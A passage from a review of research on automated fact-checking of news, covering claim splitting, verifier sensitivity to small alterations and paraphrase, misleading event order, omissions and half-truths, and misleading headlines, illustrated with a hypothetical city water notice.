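### Meaning lost in the split

Different splitting instructions tend to fail in different ways. Hu and colleagues looked at cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after the split. They found missing context, vague references, altered meaning and needless fragments. The FActScore instructions mostly produced too many fragments, while the VeriScore instructions mostly left things out.

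Having a model look for such errors and redo the split raised balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0% for the FActScore instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. That was slightly better than the 65.3% for unsplit answers, so bad splits caused much of the harm, rather than splitting itself. On a set of political claims, the gain was only half a point.

With good instructions, serious splitting errors can be rare. For *VetScore*, the researchers read 120 randomly chosen text segments and their splits. They found problems in 11, mostly minor, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. They found no invented claims.

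The largest loss in accuracy comes from splitting claims into a rigid format. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) split each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and had a language model search the evidence for each slot separately. On 1,000 claims from FEVER, the accuracy of Gemma2-9B, a small open model, fell from 88.7% to 61.1%.

The water notice shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an article claimed, "In January, the city asked 12 households to drink bottled water." The notice mentions January, 12 households and a request about bottled water, so every slot matches. But January is when residents complained, and the city didn't test the homes until February.

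Dey and Collomosse's remedy, SIFT, keeps the slots but adds a step in which the model compares the evidence with the full claim and revises its verdict. This brought Gemma2-9B back up to 78.7% on FEVER. Across three small models and four datasets, slots lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the extra step recovered 53% of the lost accuracy.

Ordinary atomic claims avoided most of the drop in scores. On FEVER, Gemma2-9B scored 93.3% with them, higher than without splitting, and another small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 87.2%, a point below its unsplit result. On a harder set with retrieved evidence, atomic claims raised Gemma2-9B's score by about two points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by five.

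Dey and Collomosse also used an entailment classifier to measure how often the passage a model cites for a "supported" verdict supports the claim. For Gemma2-9B on FEVER, this was 50% when the model judged whole claims directly and 59% with SIFT. Direct judging would therefore give an editor worse evidence to read, although its verdicts were more often right.

### Matching evidence to each part

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that splitting helps only if each part comes with its own evidence. They paired 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news with news articles published within two days of the events. A language model split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part as true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

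Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, then judged the rumours under several conditions. The scores are F1 averaged over the true and false labels.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 56.4 |
| The parts with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| The parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| The parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |

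Matched evidence raised the score by about six points, while the gain with repeated evidence could be due to chance. But the best result depends on people first labelling every part correctly, which is most of a checker's job. Without those labels, the model did slightly worse than it did on the whole rumour.

When models supplied the labels instead, on a smaller test set, Qwen3-14B scored 59.6 with evidence that people had matched to the parts, but only 43.4 with all the evidence repeated. When the researchers gave the model unlabelled parts and repeated evidence on two other fact-checking sets, the score fell by about seven points on one and stayed nearly the same on the other.

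Akhter and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their suggestion that a labeller that often answers "unverified" does less damage than one that guesses. The more cautious of their two labellers led to slightly lower scores with matched evidence and slightly higher ones with repeated evidence, and both differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

Matching claims to evidence is easier with a single reference document than with many news reports. The notice has five short points, and a model can quote the relevant one for each claim, as CLATTER's instructions require. Checking against a 40-page report is more like the rumour experiment, because the verifier may be given the right sentence and still use another.

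### Errors that pile up

Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, compared splitting claims with judging them whole when the evidence was already supplied, as it is in a news check. They used the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and the FActScore instructions, and accepted a split claim only if every part passed. The average F1 over five tests was 73.3 for whole claims and 65.7 after splitting.

The loss grew with the complexity of the claim. On the multi-article claims in HoVer, the scores were:

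| Articles needed | Whole claim | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| 3 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| 4 | 67.0 | 53.1 |

Splitting is supposed to make complicated claims easier to check. But these claims also yield more parts, which creates more chances for a false alarm, and they often depend on links between facts that splitting can break. The experiment doesn't show which of these problems did more harm.

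Zheng and Lee propose having one model reason through the whole claim. They noticed that GPT-4o, when asked to reason step by step, checks each key fact in turn without a separate splitting step. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to do the same. It first learned from GPT-4o's explanations of correct verdicts. It then wrote an argument for each possible verdict and learned to prefer the one for the correct verdict.

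The trained model averaged 85.4 on the five tests, far above MiniCheck, but the tests came from the same datasets as the trained model's training examples. On LLM-AggreFact, which it had not trained on, it scored 77.1, against 76.6 for MiniCheck and 79.4 for GPT-4o. So there is good evidence that splitting hurt MiniCheck on these claims, but little evidence that the trained model is much better than MiniCheck on unfamiliar text.

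The reasoning model still splits the claim, but it has the full sentence available throughout. SIFT's extra step restores the same context afterward. Both results suggest that the harm comes from judging fragments in isolation.

### When to split

Splitting works better for some kinds of error than others. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, whether a reference text fully supported, partly supported or did not support an answer. The models split the answer into claims under one prompt, judged it as a whole under another, and under a third split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part.

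Splitting the answer into claims did as well as judging it whole, or slightly better, when the bad answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference (96 to 98% accuracy against 93 to 97%). It did worse when the bad answers were correct but left out half of the reference's content, scoring 55 to 78% against 70 to 85%, because a list of the answer's claims has no entry for something the answer omitted. Splitting the reference did best on these answers, at 87 to 98%.

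Checking the article against every point in the reference is usually too strict for news, because a short article may leave things out. In a further test, Zhang had models write their own answers, and the prompt that split the reference accepted only 16 to 38% of the complete answers. Zhang also labelled 60 examples by hand, counting correct but incomplete answers as supported. With those labels, splitting the answer beat judging it whole, but only by one or two examples.

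Overall, the experiments favour splitting when the text has several sentences, the verifier is small, and the likely errors are added or altered facts. HallDetect's results on news summaries fit this pattern. A strong model that judges one short sentence gains little from splitting and may lose accuracy.

A newsroom with a strong verifier could therefore give it one sentence at a time, with the rest of the article for context, and ask for a verdict and a quoted passage for each fact. The editor still gets a list that shows where the error is, and the verifier judges each fact within its full sentence. Apart from the news summaries, most of these tests used encyclopedia claims, chatbot answers or rumours, so the newsroom should first compare this method with full splitting on its own articles.

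## Small alterations and paraphrase

Whatever size of claim a newsroom chooses, its verifier has to notice when a single word has changed. The water notice contains the sentence "The mayor said that pipe replacement could begin in May." Compare it with two claims:

- "The mayor said that pipe replacement will begin in May."
- "According to the mayor, crews might start putting in new pipes in May."

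The claim with "will" copies nine of the sentence's ten words but presents a possibility as a certainty, while the claim with "might" is faithful but shares little of the wording. A common measure of copying is the proportion of a claim's pairs of adjacent words that also occur in the source. The unfaithful claim scores 7 out of 9 and the faithful one 2 out of 12, so anyone who relied on this measure would choose the wrong claim.

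Verifiers also seem to treat shared wording as evidence of support. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran five verifiers, including GPT-4 Turbo and three MiniCheck models, on LLM-AggreFact and grouped the claims by how much wording they copied from the reference document. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied the most. They also rejected supported claims more often when those claims copied the least. A genuine report with one changed detail shares nearly all its wording with the original, so verifiers may miss the change.

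### Eight kinds of alteration

The table shows eight small alterations to the water notice. The rows on scope and certainty are claims B and C from the original article.

| What changes | Altered claim | What the verifier must notice |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Tests found too much lead in 21 of 240 homes. | The notice gives 12. |
| Date | The city sampled the homes in January. | January was the month of the complaints. The sampling was in February. |
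| Name | The county asked 12 households to drink bottled water. | The city made the request. |
| Scope | The city asked households east of the river to drink bottled water. | The request went to only 12 of them. |
| Certainty | Pipe replacement will begin in May. | The mayor said only that it could. |
| Cause | Residents complained because tests had found lead. | The complaints came before the tests. |
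| Negation | Residents have reported illnesses. | Nobody has reported one. |
| Who said it | Doctors said that pipe replacement could begin in May. | The remark is the mayor's. |

A verifier can't catch all of these alterations by looking up each word. The notice contains "January" and everything in the claim about May except the doctors. The verifier has to check which facts belong together.

An older list of error types comes from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a benchmark built on summaries of news articles. Its categories are a wrong predicate (roughly, the verb), a wrong person or thing, a wrong circumstance such as time or place, a pronoun that points to the wrong thing, a wrong link between statements, information from outside the article, and grammar so bad that the sentence means nothing. Researchers still use it, for example to test language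 models as critics in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025). The list has no separate category for changes in certainty or scope. Replacing "could" with "will" would probably count as a predicate error, as would a plain negation, although the negation is much easier to see.

Newspapers' own mistakes are mostly small too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorts 234 corrections that the Japanese business daily Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. A wrong word accounted for 121 of them and a wrong number for 79. Among narrower categories, wrong names were the most common (57), followed by errors spanning a whole phrase (30), wrong figures (29) and wrong dates (24). In one case Nikkei had reported that a budget had gone to parliament when it was only expected to. In others it gave two tons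 instead of 20,000, or a price per barrel instead of per gallon.

Mistakes of scale and unit are rare in language models' output. Iwamoto and colleagues examined 620 false answers from two collections of model errors, and only one involved the scale of a number, a unit, or a Japanese character with the same sound as the right one. A verifier that does well on model errors may therefore have had little exposure to some ordinary human mistakes.

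### How often verifiers notice

The available detection rates differ widely, but they come from tests with different texts and models, so they can't be used to rank the eight kinds by difficulty.

**Numbers and dates.** *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) changed the figures in claims so that the correct verdict flipped. A model trained only on unaltered claims gave the right verdict on the altered ones less than 13% of the time. It almost always kept its old verdict, which suggests it barely used the figures. An earlier test, *NumPert* (2025), changed numbers in six ways, such as approximating them, giving a range or replacing them at random. Every leading model tested was highly vulnerable, especially to hidden and negative numbers.

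**Names, scope, negation and speaker.** Strong models do much better on these when they have the whole source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York State's highest court. Half of the claims contradict the decision because of one of four alterations:

- replacing a name with another from the same decision
- reversing the outcome, for example from "affirmed" to "reversed"
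- changing a condition, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of"
- attributing the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse

Seven language models judged each claim against the full decision, and the best reached 97% accuracy. They had more trouble with claims that the decision neither supports nor rules out, such as one that adds a plausible filing date. Accuracy fell most when a claim mentioned a relevant earlier case that the decision never cites. In news, the equivalent would be an invented remark by a plausible expert.

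In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues asked four large language models to list every error in 1,265 short news summaries. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it listed were real. Newer models probably do better.

The errors that the models missed most often were additions that were true but not in the article. For example, a summary named the asteroid on which a Japanese spacecraft had landed, although the article didn't. Annotators replaced true additions that GPT-4o had missed with false ones, and GPT-4o then caught 88% of the false ones. It had apparently been checking the summaries partly against its own knowledge.

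That habit can also distort verdicts when the document contradicts what the model has learned. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, gave GPT-4o-mini altered Wikipedia articles along with summaries. The model scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the reference was accurate, and in 3.1% when the reference contradicted what the model had learned. That rate is low, but news often includes facts that have changed since a model's training.

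**Certainty and cause.** None of these studies gives a separate detection rate for changes of certainty or cause, but Peisakhovsky and colleagues' examples of missed errors include a summary that said a spacecraft "will return" samples it had already brought back. The closest evidence on broken logic comes from *C2-Faith* (2026), which replaced one step in a chain of reasoning with a plausible step that didn't follow. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% depending on the kind of edit, and the similarity between the new and old steps didn't predict it. The steps were mostly mathematical, which makes them more explicit than a reporter's "after" or "because".

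### Articles altered by controlled amounts

In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) produced the largest of these sets of altered news. They collected 3,712 articles in English, Russian and Kazakh from news sites in Kazakhstan, and had language models write 8,301 altered versions at three levels of severity. Some versions contradict the original and others add invented details. For a third group of 2,635, the models had to keep every number and date unchanged while distorting the logic, causes or order of events.

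A checker that compares only figures would pass every article in that third group. A checker that splits "A because B" into two claims might also pass them all, because it loses the link between A and B.

The study doesn't measure how well verifiers catch such distortions, because its detectors were given only the article, not the original. The best detector sorted altered articles into the three groups correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for guessing.

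A long source makes a single error harder to find. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) took expert summaries of book chapters and changed about half of them by one sentence, which either contradicted the original or added something invented. The chapters averaged about 5,100 tokens and the summaries about 500. Splitting the summary into claims and checking each with GPT-4o-mini gave a balanced accuracy of 54%, and asking the same model about the whole summary gave 57%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

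A small model trained on the same kind of alteration reached a reported 67%, but its reported precision and recall imply less than 60%, so its lead may be smaller. GPT-4o-mini is also well behind current models, so the test is better evidence that length matters than of how large the problem is now.

Another approach is to add errors to a text in stages and see whether a checker's score falls at each one. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had a model write five versions of a correct answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of errors. In one example, the mildest error changes the date the American Declaration of Independence was adopted from 4 July to 5 August 1776. Scores based on splitting the text into claims tracked the level of error more closely than scores from a language model that judged the whole answer. The checkers compared each version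 with the correct answer, not with a source document, which makes the task easier than checking a news article against a report.

Gharsallah and colleagues also describe a test with 2,400 damaged answers, in which language model judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Iwamoto and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to mark wrong words in Nikkei articles without a source to check against. Its F1 score was 52% on errors that a program had inserted and 17% on errors that the newspaper had later corrected. A reference document would help with both, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about results on artificial alterations, including the 97% on court decisions.

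### Faithful rewording and false alarms

Rewording causes the opposite problem, in which the score changes although the meaning doesn't. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that contained errors, along with versions that people had minimally corrected, and had GPT-4 reword the summaries without changing the meaning. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and stay nearly the same after a rewording. For some checkers, the score changed more after the rewording than after the correction. SummaC and AlignScore were among those that reacted too strongly to rewording.

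MiniCheck's score often fell when a sentence expressed the same meaning with a negation, so "The city knows of no illnesses" might score lower than "Nobody has reported an illness", although an editor would accept either. GPT-4o-mini, prompted for a direct judgment, was the steadiest of the six checkers and consistently scored the corrected summaries higher.

Some false alarms come from reading too literally. In the false alarms that Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined, models flagged harmless changes of wording as errors and failed to make simple deductions from the article. The models also listed facts that the summary had left out, despite instructions to check only what it contained.

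A good rewrite often combines facts from distant parts of a report, which causes trouble for verifiers that read long documents in pieces. Godbole and Jia ran one verifier on whole documents and on 500-token pieces, then looked at claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single piece. On 8 of the 11 datasets, splitting the document changed more than 10% of these verdicts from supported to unsupported. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

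Claims and references differ most in wording when ordinary people write about technical subjects. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested programs that search for evidence and then judge the claim. The program that did best on expert-written scientific claims had an F1 score of 0.70 on them, but 0.31 on social media posts about the climate, which were also checked against scientific abstracts. Part of the drop came from the search, since the program had to search 394,000 abstracts for the posts and about 5,000 for the expert claims. A news checker that already has its reference document doesn't have to search, but it still has to match everyday language to official language.

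Detectors that see only the article can flag it just because it has been rewritten. Aristombayeva and colleagues had a model rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles without changing any facts. One detector wrongly flagged 35% of the originals and all of the rewrites. Another wrongly flagged 22% of the originals and 59% of the rewrites. A reconstructed article is a rewrite, so a newsroom that used such a detector would get false alarms on much of its faithful output.

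### Rewording that hides a contradiction

Rewording can also make a real contradiction harder to see. The claim "The city began testing before anyone had complained" gives no dates, so to reject it, a verifier has to find the January complaints and the February tests in the notice and work out their order.

In Godbole and Jia's data, though, the verifiers on average caught a larger share of the unsupported claims that used their own words than of those that closely copied the document. Most of those claims came from models and weren't designed to evade detection, so a deliberate contradiction could be harder to catch. Ramprasad and Wallace, however, found that every checker did worse on summaries where surface features, such as shared words, pointed to the wrong verdict.

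### What helps

**Training on near-identical pairs** has the largest measured effect. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, training on all six kinds of altered number raised accuracy from under 13% to between 96% and 100%. The test used the same kinds of change as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model would detect "will" in place of "could". MiniCheck was trained on pairs of documents that differ by one sentence, yet harmless negations still lower its scores. AlignScore's training data included paraphrases, but rewording still changed its scores too much. A verifier for news probably needs training on both altered claims and faithful rewordings of the same sentences, with examples of each of the eight kinds.

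Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average F1 score of their four models from 0.46 to 0.60 and the share of errors found from 41% to 57%. Asking for a list of errors identified more of the unfaithful summaries than asking whether a summary was faithful, but it also raised more false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), however, found that reasoning improves overall accuracy but can reduce the share of errors caught when users will tolerate few false alarms.

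Quoting the relevant passage from the reference document puts its wording next to the claim's. Eliav and colleagues' models found the right passage far more often when told to look for one. People can still overlook the difference, as Chu and colleagues' participants often did even when the contradicting passages were shown in red.

A short description of the mismatch may be clearer than a highlight. In Peisakhovsky and colleagues' format, the model might write that the summary gives both Apollo 11 astronauts' ages as 39 but the article gives Neil Armstrong's as 38. The researchers didn't test whether such descriptions help readers notice errors.

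*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes rewording a claim several times and scoring every version, and reports that this makes verification of single claims more robust. If the verdict changes with the wording, the program can treat the claim as doubtful. Checking every version multiplies the number of checks, and the model that rewords the claim could change its meaning, for example by turning "could" into "will".

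An editor can settle borderline cases, but there may be many of them. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that AlignScore gave more than 40% of claims a score between 0.1 and 0.9. At that rate, an editor would have to check at least eight claims in a 20-claim article.

Disagreement between verifiers may also signal doubt, but it is common. Godbole and Jia compared the claims flagged by GPT-4 Turbo with those flagged by a MiniCheck model of similar overall accuracy. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one model were flagged by both. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that even a single verifier can give different verdicts on identical requests.

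Sending only doubtful claims to a person probably misses many small alterations, because a near-copy of the source tends to get a high score. A simple program could help by finding the closest sentence in the reference document and marking the words that differ. The editor would then see "could" next to "will" even if the verifier had passed the claim. This wouldn't work for paraphrases, where almost every word differs.

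People also miss small errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model suggest possible errors in 500 summaries that earlier annotators had judged faithful. They reviewed each suggestion themselves and found real errors in 128 of the summaries, which raised the number of known errors across the whole collection by 31%. They also removed 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real.

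An editor who works this way should expect many wrong suggestions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited claims that a verifier had flagged in answers about heart disease and found that only 45% to 51% were real errors. The rest were verifier mistakes, differences between sources, or mismatches between guideline versions. Godbole and Jia recommend testing a verifier by hand on claims ranging from near-copies of the source to free paraphrases before relying on it for a new kind of text.

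## True statements that mislead together

The alterations described so far all change at least one claim. A writer can also mislead readers without changing any. Suppose the Harwick article ran like this:

> Harwick's mayor said pipe replacement could begin in May. Residents complained about their water. The city sampled 240 homes and found lead above the legal limit in 12.

The notice supports every sentence, so the article passes a claim-by-claim check. But the article puts the statements in a different order, and many readers will take that order as chronological and conclude that the mayor had planned new pipes before anyone complained. In the notice, the complaints came in January and the tests in February, and the mayor's remark reads as a response to the results.

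Researchers call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering". *JANUS* (2026) tests how language models slant true facts towards a goal. It builds on research into paltering and on studies showing that the order of arguments affects how people interpret them.

### Events out of order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of texts that mislead by rearranging true statements. In its opening example, Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. If the text puts the outing first, the same events suggest that Amy provoked the violence.

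The benchmark has 1,303 source texts, each with a correct summary. Of these, 637 are literary works and 666 are transcripts of television series. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. The team turned each summary into four misleading versions:

1. GPT-4o-mini split the summary into a list of events in the order in which they happened.
2. A program shuffled the list by a controlled amount.
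3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new text from the shuffled list, one event at a time. At each step, the prompt told it that the new event happened after everything already in the text. When the model received the whole list at once, it often failed to keep the shuffled order.

The amount of shuffling depends on inversions, which are pairs of events that have swapped their order. For a list of n events:

shuffle degree = inversions ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

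The denominator is the largest possible number of inversions, so a score of 0 means the original order and 1 means a complete reversal. The Harwick article has three events, which form three pairs. It moves the mayor's remark ahead of both the complaints and the sampling but keeps those two in the right order, so it has 2 inversions out of 3, or 0.67.

The share of event pairs whose order is swapped is 0.80 to 0.90 at the easy level, 0.55 to 0.65 at medium, 0.30 to 0.40 at hard and 0.05 to 0.15 at extreme. Less shuffling makes the deception harder to spot. A story of ten events has 45 pairs, so the extreme level swaps only three to six of them. Two annotators checked 200 of the misleading texts and found that, at every level, at least 96% had a different meaning from the correct summary and at least 98% kept its events intact.

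Zheng and colleagues then measured how well checkers could tell the correct summaries from the misleading ones. They used AUC, the probability that a checker scores a random correct summary above a random misleading one, so guessing would give 50%. They tested GPT-4o-mini, five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Each of these models read the whole summary and its source. They also tested FActScore, AlignScore, two versions of SummaC and three measures of word overlap. The table shows the main results, including those for DoveScore, the team's own method.

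| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, whole text | 61.1% | 60.9% | 58.4% | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| AlignScore | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
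| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

The best existing checker, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, reached only 64%. The same model inside FActScore did no better than a coin flip.

GPT-4o-mini and the open models are much weaker than today's best models, which would probably score higher when they read the whole text. A better model would help FActScore much less, because the method never compares one event with another, so even a perfect verifier would pass every event in a shuffled story. The benchmark also differs from news. Its texts are stories in English, and a language model wrote the misleading versions. News reports usually contain dates, which could reveal that events are out of order.

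### Checking the order as well

DoveScore first sorts the claims into two kinds. Event facts are things that happened at some point, such as a resignation. Descriptive facts don't depend on order, such as that octopuses have three hearts. A verifier checks all of them against the source. The program then lists the supported events twice, once in the source's order and once in the order of the text under test, and works out the shuffle degree between the two lists. The final score is:

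DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

- α is the share of facts that are events.
- E is the share of events that the source supports.
- O is 1 minus the shuffle degree.
- D is the share of descriptive facts that the source supports.

Suppose the Harwick article also mentioned that the 12 homes are east of the river. It would then have three events and one descriptive fact, all supported, so α would be 0.75 and O would be 0.33. The score would be 0.75 × 1 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.5. FActScore would give the same article 1.

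On MontageLie, DoveScore beat FActScore by almost 15 points and AlignScore by more than 8. It beat GPT-4o-mini, which read the whole text, by only one point, and scored slightly lower at the extreme level. Its advantage for an editor is that the two lists can show which events have moved. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs further work.

The formula also gives little weight to small changes in order. In an article with ten events, swapping two neighbouring events lowers O from 1 to only 0.98, although one swap can make a cause look like an effect. A newsroom should therefore look at each swapped pair instead of relying on the score.

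Most news reports open with the latest development and give the background afterwards, so a fair checker has to compare the order of events that readers will infer, which may differ from the order of the sentences. Adding "in January" to the second Harwick sentence and "in February" to the third would largely correct the false impression without reordering the sentences. When Zheng and colleagues had a model retell their texts with flashbacks and other devices, the checkers' scores barely changed. That is a good sign, but it would also happen with a checker that gives nearly every text a similar score.

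### Facts left out

A second version of the Harwick article keeps the events in order and leaves things out:

> Harwick residents complained about their water in January. In February, tests found lead above the legal limit in 12 homes, and the city has asked the people who live there to drink bottled water.

The notice supports all of this too. The article omits that nobody has reported an illness, so some readers will assume people are sick. It also omits that the city tested 240 homes, so some may assume most of the tested homes failed. Neither omitted fact is on the checker's list of claims.

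Leaving out a fact can even reverse the impression a number gives. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politician who cut the national debt by 15% after it had risen by 20% in the same term. A debt of 100 would have grown to 120 and then shrunk to 102, ending the term higher than it began.

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits "critical hidden evidence", information that would make the claim's implied message much less plausible. In its example, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest level in 50 years and that this shows the government's policies work. The figure is right, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and the figure no longer counted many people who had given up looking. The politician also left out strong hiring in hospitality and retail, but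 that omission is harmless because including it wouldn't weaken the message.

Their program, TRACER, reviews the verdict of an ordinary fact-checking program in four steps:

1. A classifier marks each sentence of the evidence as presented in the claim or hidden.
2. A language model writes down the message that the claim implies.
3. The model lists the assumptions behind that message and asks whether it would become less likely if each one were false. For the assumptions that matter, the program looks for hidden evidence that supports or contradicts them.
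4. The model reconsiders the original verdict in the light of that evidence.

One test claim was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had risen, so the first program rated it true. TRACER inferred that the claim blamed Obama's policies, found evidence that rates had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

For the test, the team collected 14,994 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and counted those rated "Mostly True" or "Half True" as half-true. HiSS, an existing program that checks a claim part by part, caught 38% of the half-truths on its own and 67% with TRACER. Adding TRACER also raised its F1 score for half-truths from 44.4 to 60.5, but only 55% of the claims it then labelled half-true were half-true by PolitiFact's ratings.

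The team added the steps one at a time to see which helped. Inferring the message raised the F1 score to 50.9, and listing assumptions raised it to 61.2 but produced more false alarms. Testing which assumptions mattered lowered the F1 score by less than a point but raised the average score across all three labels from 61.7 to 65.7.

These results depend on a lot of human help. The evidence came from PolitiFact articles, whose writers had already found the missing context, and the model learned to infer messages from examples based on PolitiFact's rulings. A newsroom that checks text against one document has neither this evidence nor these examples.

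In *Debating the Unspoken*, a search program picked 20 passages of evidence for each claim from about 42,000 documents. One language model then played a politician who defends the claim, another played a scientist who looks for missing context, and a third judged the debate. With GPT-4o-mini in all three roles, the F1 score for half-truths was 56.5, compared with 41.5 for a single model with the same evidence. When the models received PolitiFact's full evidence instead, the debate scored 61.1, no better than HiSS with TRACER.

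The debate helped in checking a claim that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his Olympic medal to raise money for Ukrainian children. The claim was true, but the auction took place in 2012, and readers would probably connect it with the war that began in 2022. The single model accepted the claim, while the debate ended with a rating of "half-true".

On AVeriTeC, whose claims come from many fact-checking organisations, the debate system scored only 23.8 on the label closest to this problem, which covers conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. Tang and colleagues reviewed 50 of the system's mistakes on PolitiFact claims. In 28 of them, it made the ordinary checking error of overlooking a number, date or limit in the claim itself. Tang and colleagues also report that the system sometimes downgrades true claims to half-true over minor objections.

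### When the document leaves it out too

All these methods work only if the evidence contains the missing fact. If the city's notice had also left out illness, comparing the text with the notice would not reveal the omission.

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches other news coverage for facts missing from an article. Its program, OmiGraph, collects similar articles from the three days before publication and splits all the text into short segments. A language model suggests why the writer might have left a segment out, for example to play down a political motive. A neural network combines this information with signals from an ordinary misinformation detector.

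All nine detectors the team tried improved, by 2 to 17 F1 points. A simple one based on BERT, an older language model, improved from 71.1 to 75.3 on English posts and from 78.5 to 84.1 on Chinese ones.

The source of the gain is less clear. When a language model invented the missing content without drawing on real articles, the English score still reached 73.4 or 74.2, depending on the prompt. More than half of the improvement was therefore possible without the facts the writer had omitted. The network may be learning what misinformation typically leaves out. The labels also mark posts as real or fake, so the test doesn't measure whether the program finds misleading omissions.

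The team had a model classify the omissions in 500 articles in each language. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and other people's views, while genuine news more often simplified complicated issues. Since both kinds of article leave things out, an omission alone is weak evidence of misinformation.

### Headlines and the articles behind them

The obvious reference document for a headline is the article underneath it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, collected 6,000 news previews, each made up of a headline and a picture, and labelled half of them as misleading. Many readers see only the preview. The team cites research finding that people share over 75% of links on social media without clicking on them.

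GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labeled the previews. Each model described what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then from the full article, and called the preview misleading if the two differed substantially. The team kept only the previews on which the models agreed. Human annotators matched the labels in over 94% of cases. Keeping only these previews removes the borderline ones, so the figures below probably overstate how well the models perform.

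| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard (8B, trained for this task) | 88% | 16% |

The reasoning versions often treated small, harmless differences as misleading. For the larger model, reasoning led to more false alarms without increasing the number of misleading cases caught. OMGuard, the team's own system, is a small model trained to explain how the impression from the preview differs from that of the article.

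About two-thirds of the misleading previews lacked background or a condition. This is often easy to fix, and the team had models rewrite the headlines with at most three extra words. OMGuard both found and corrected 75% of the misleading previews, against 27% for the same model without the training. Knowing why a headline was misleading helped a great deal, as models that knew only that it was misleading fixed 17%. When the picture caused the false impression, a new headline worked only 46% of the time.

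The method would also suit reconstructed articles. A model could describe what a reader would conclude from the Harwick article and from the notice, then compare the two conclusions. Li and colleagues worked with very short texts, so the method would need testing on longer ones.

### Two people merged into one

True facts about different people can also mislead when a text presents them as facts about one person. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on a swimmer of that name, born in 1936, and on an American football figure who died in 1970. The model's biography described one man with the swimmer's birth and the football figure's death. Each fact has support somewhere in Wikipedia, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore.

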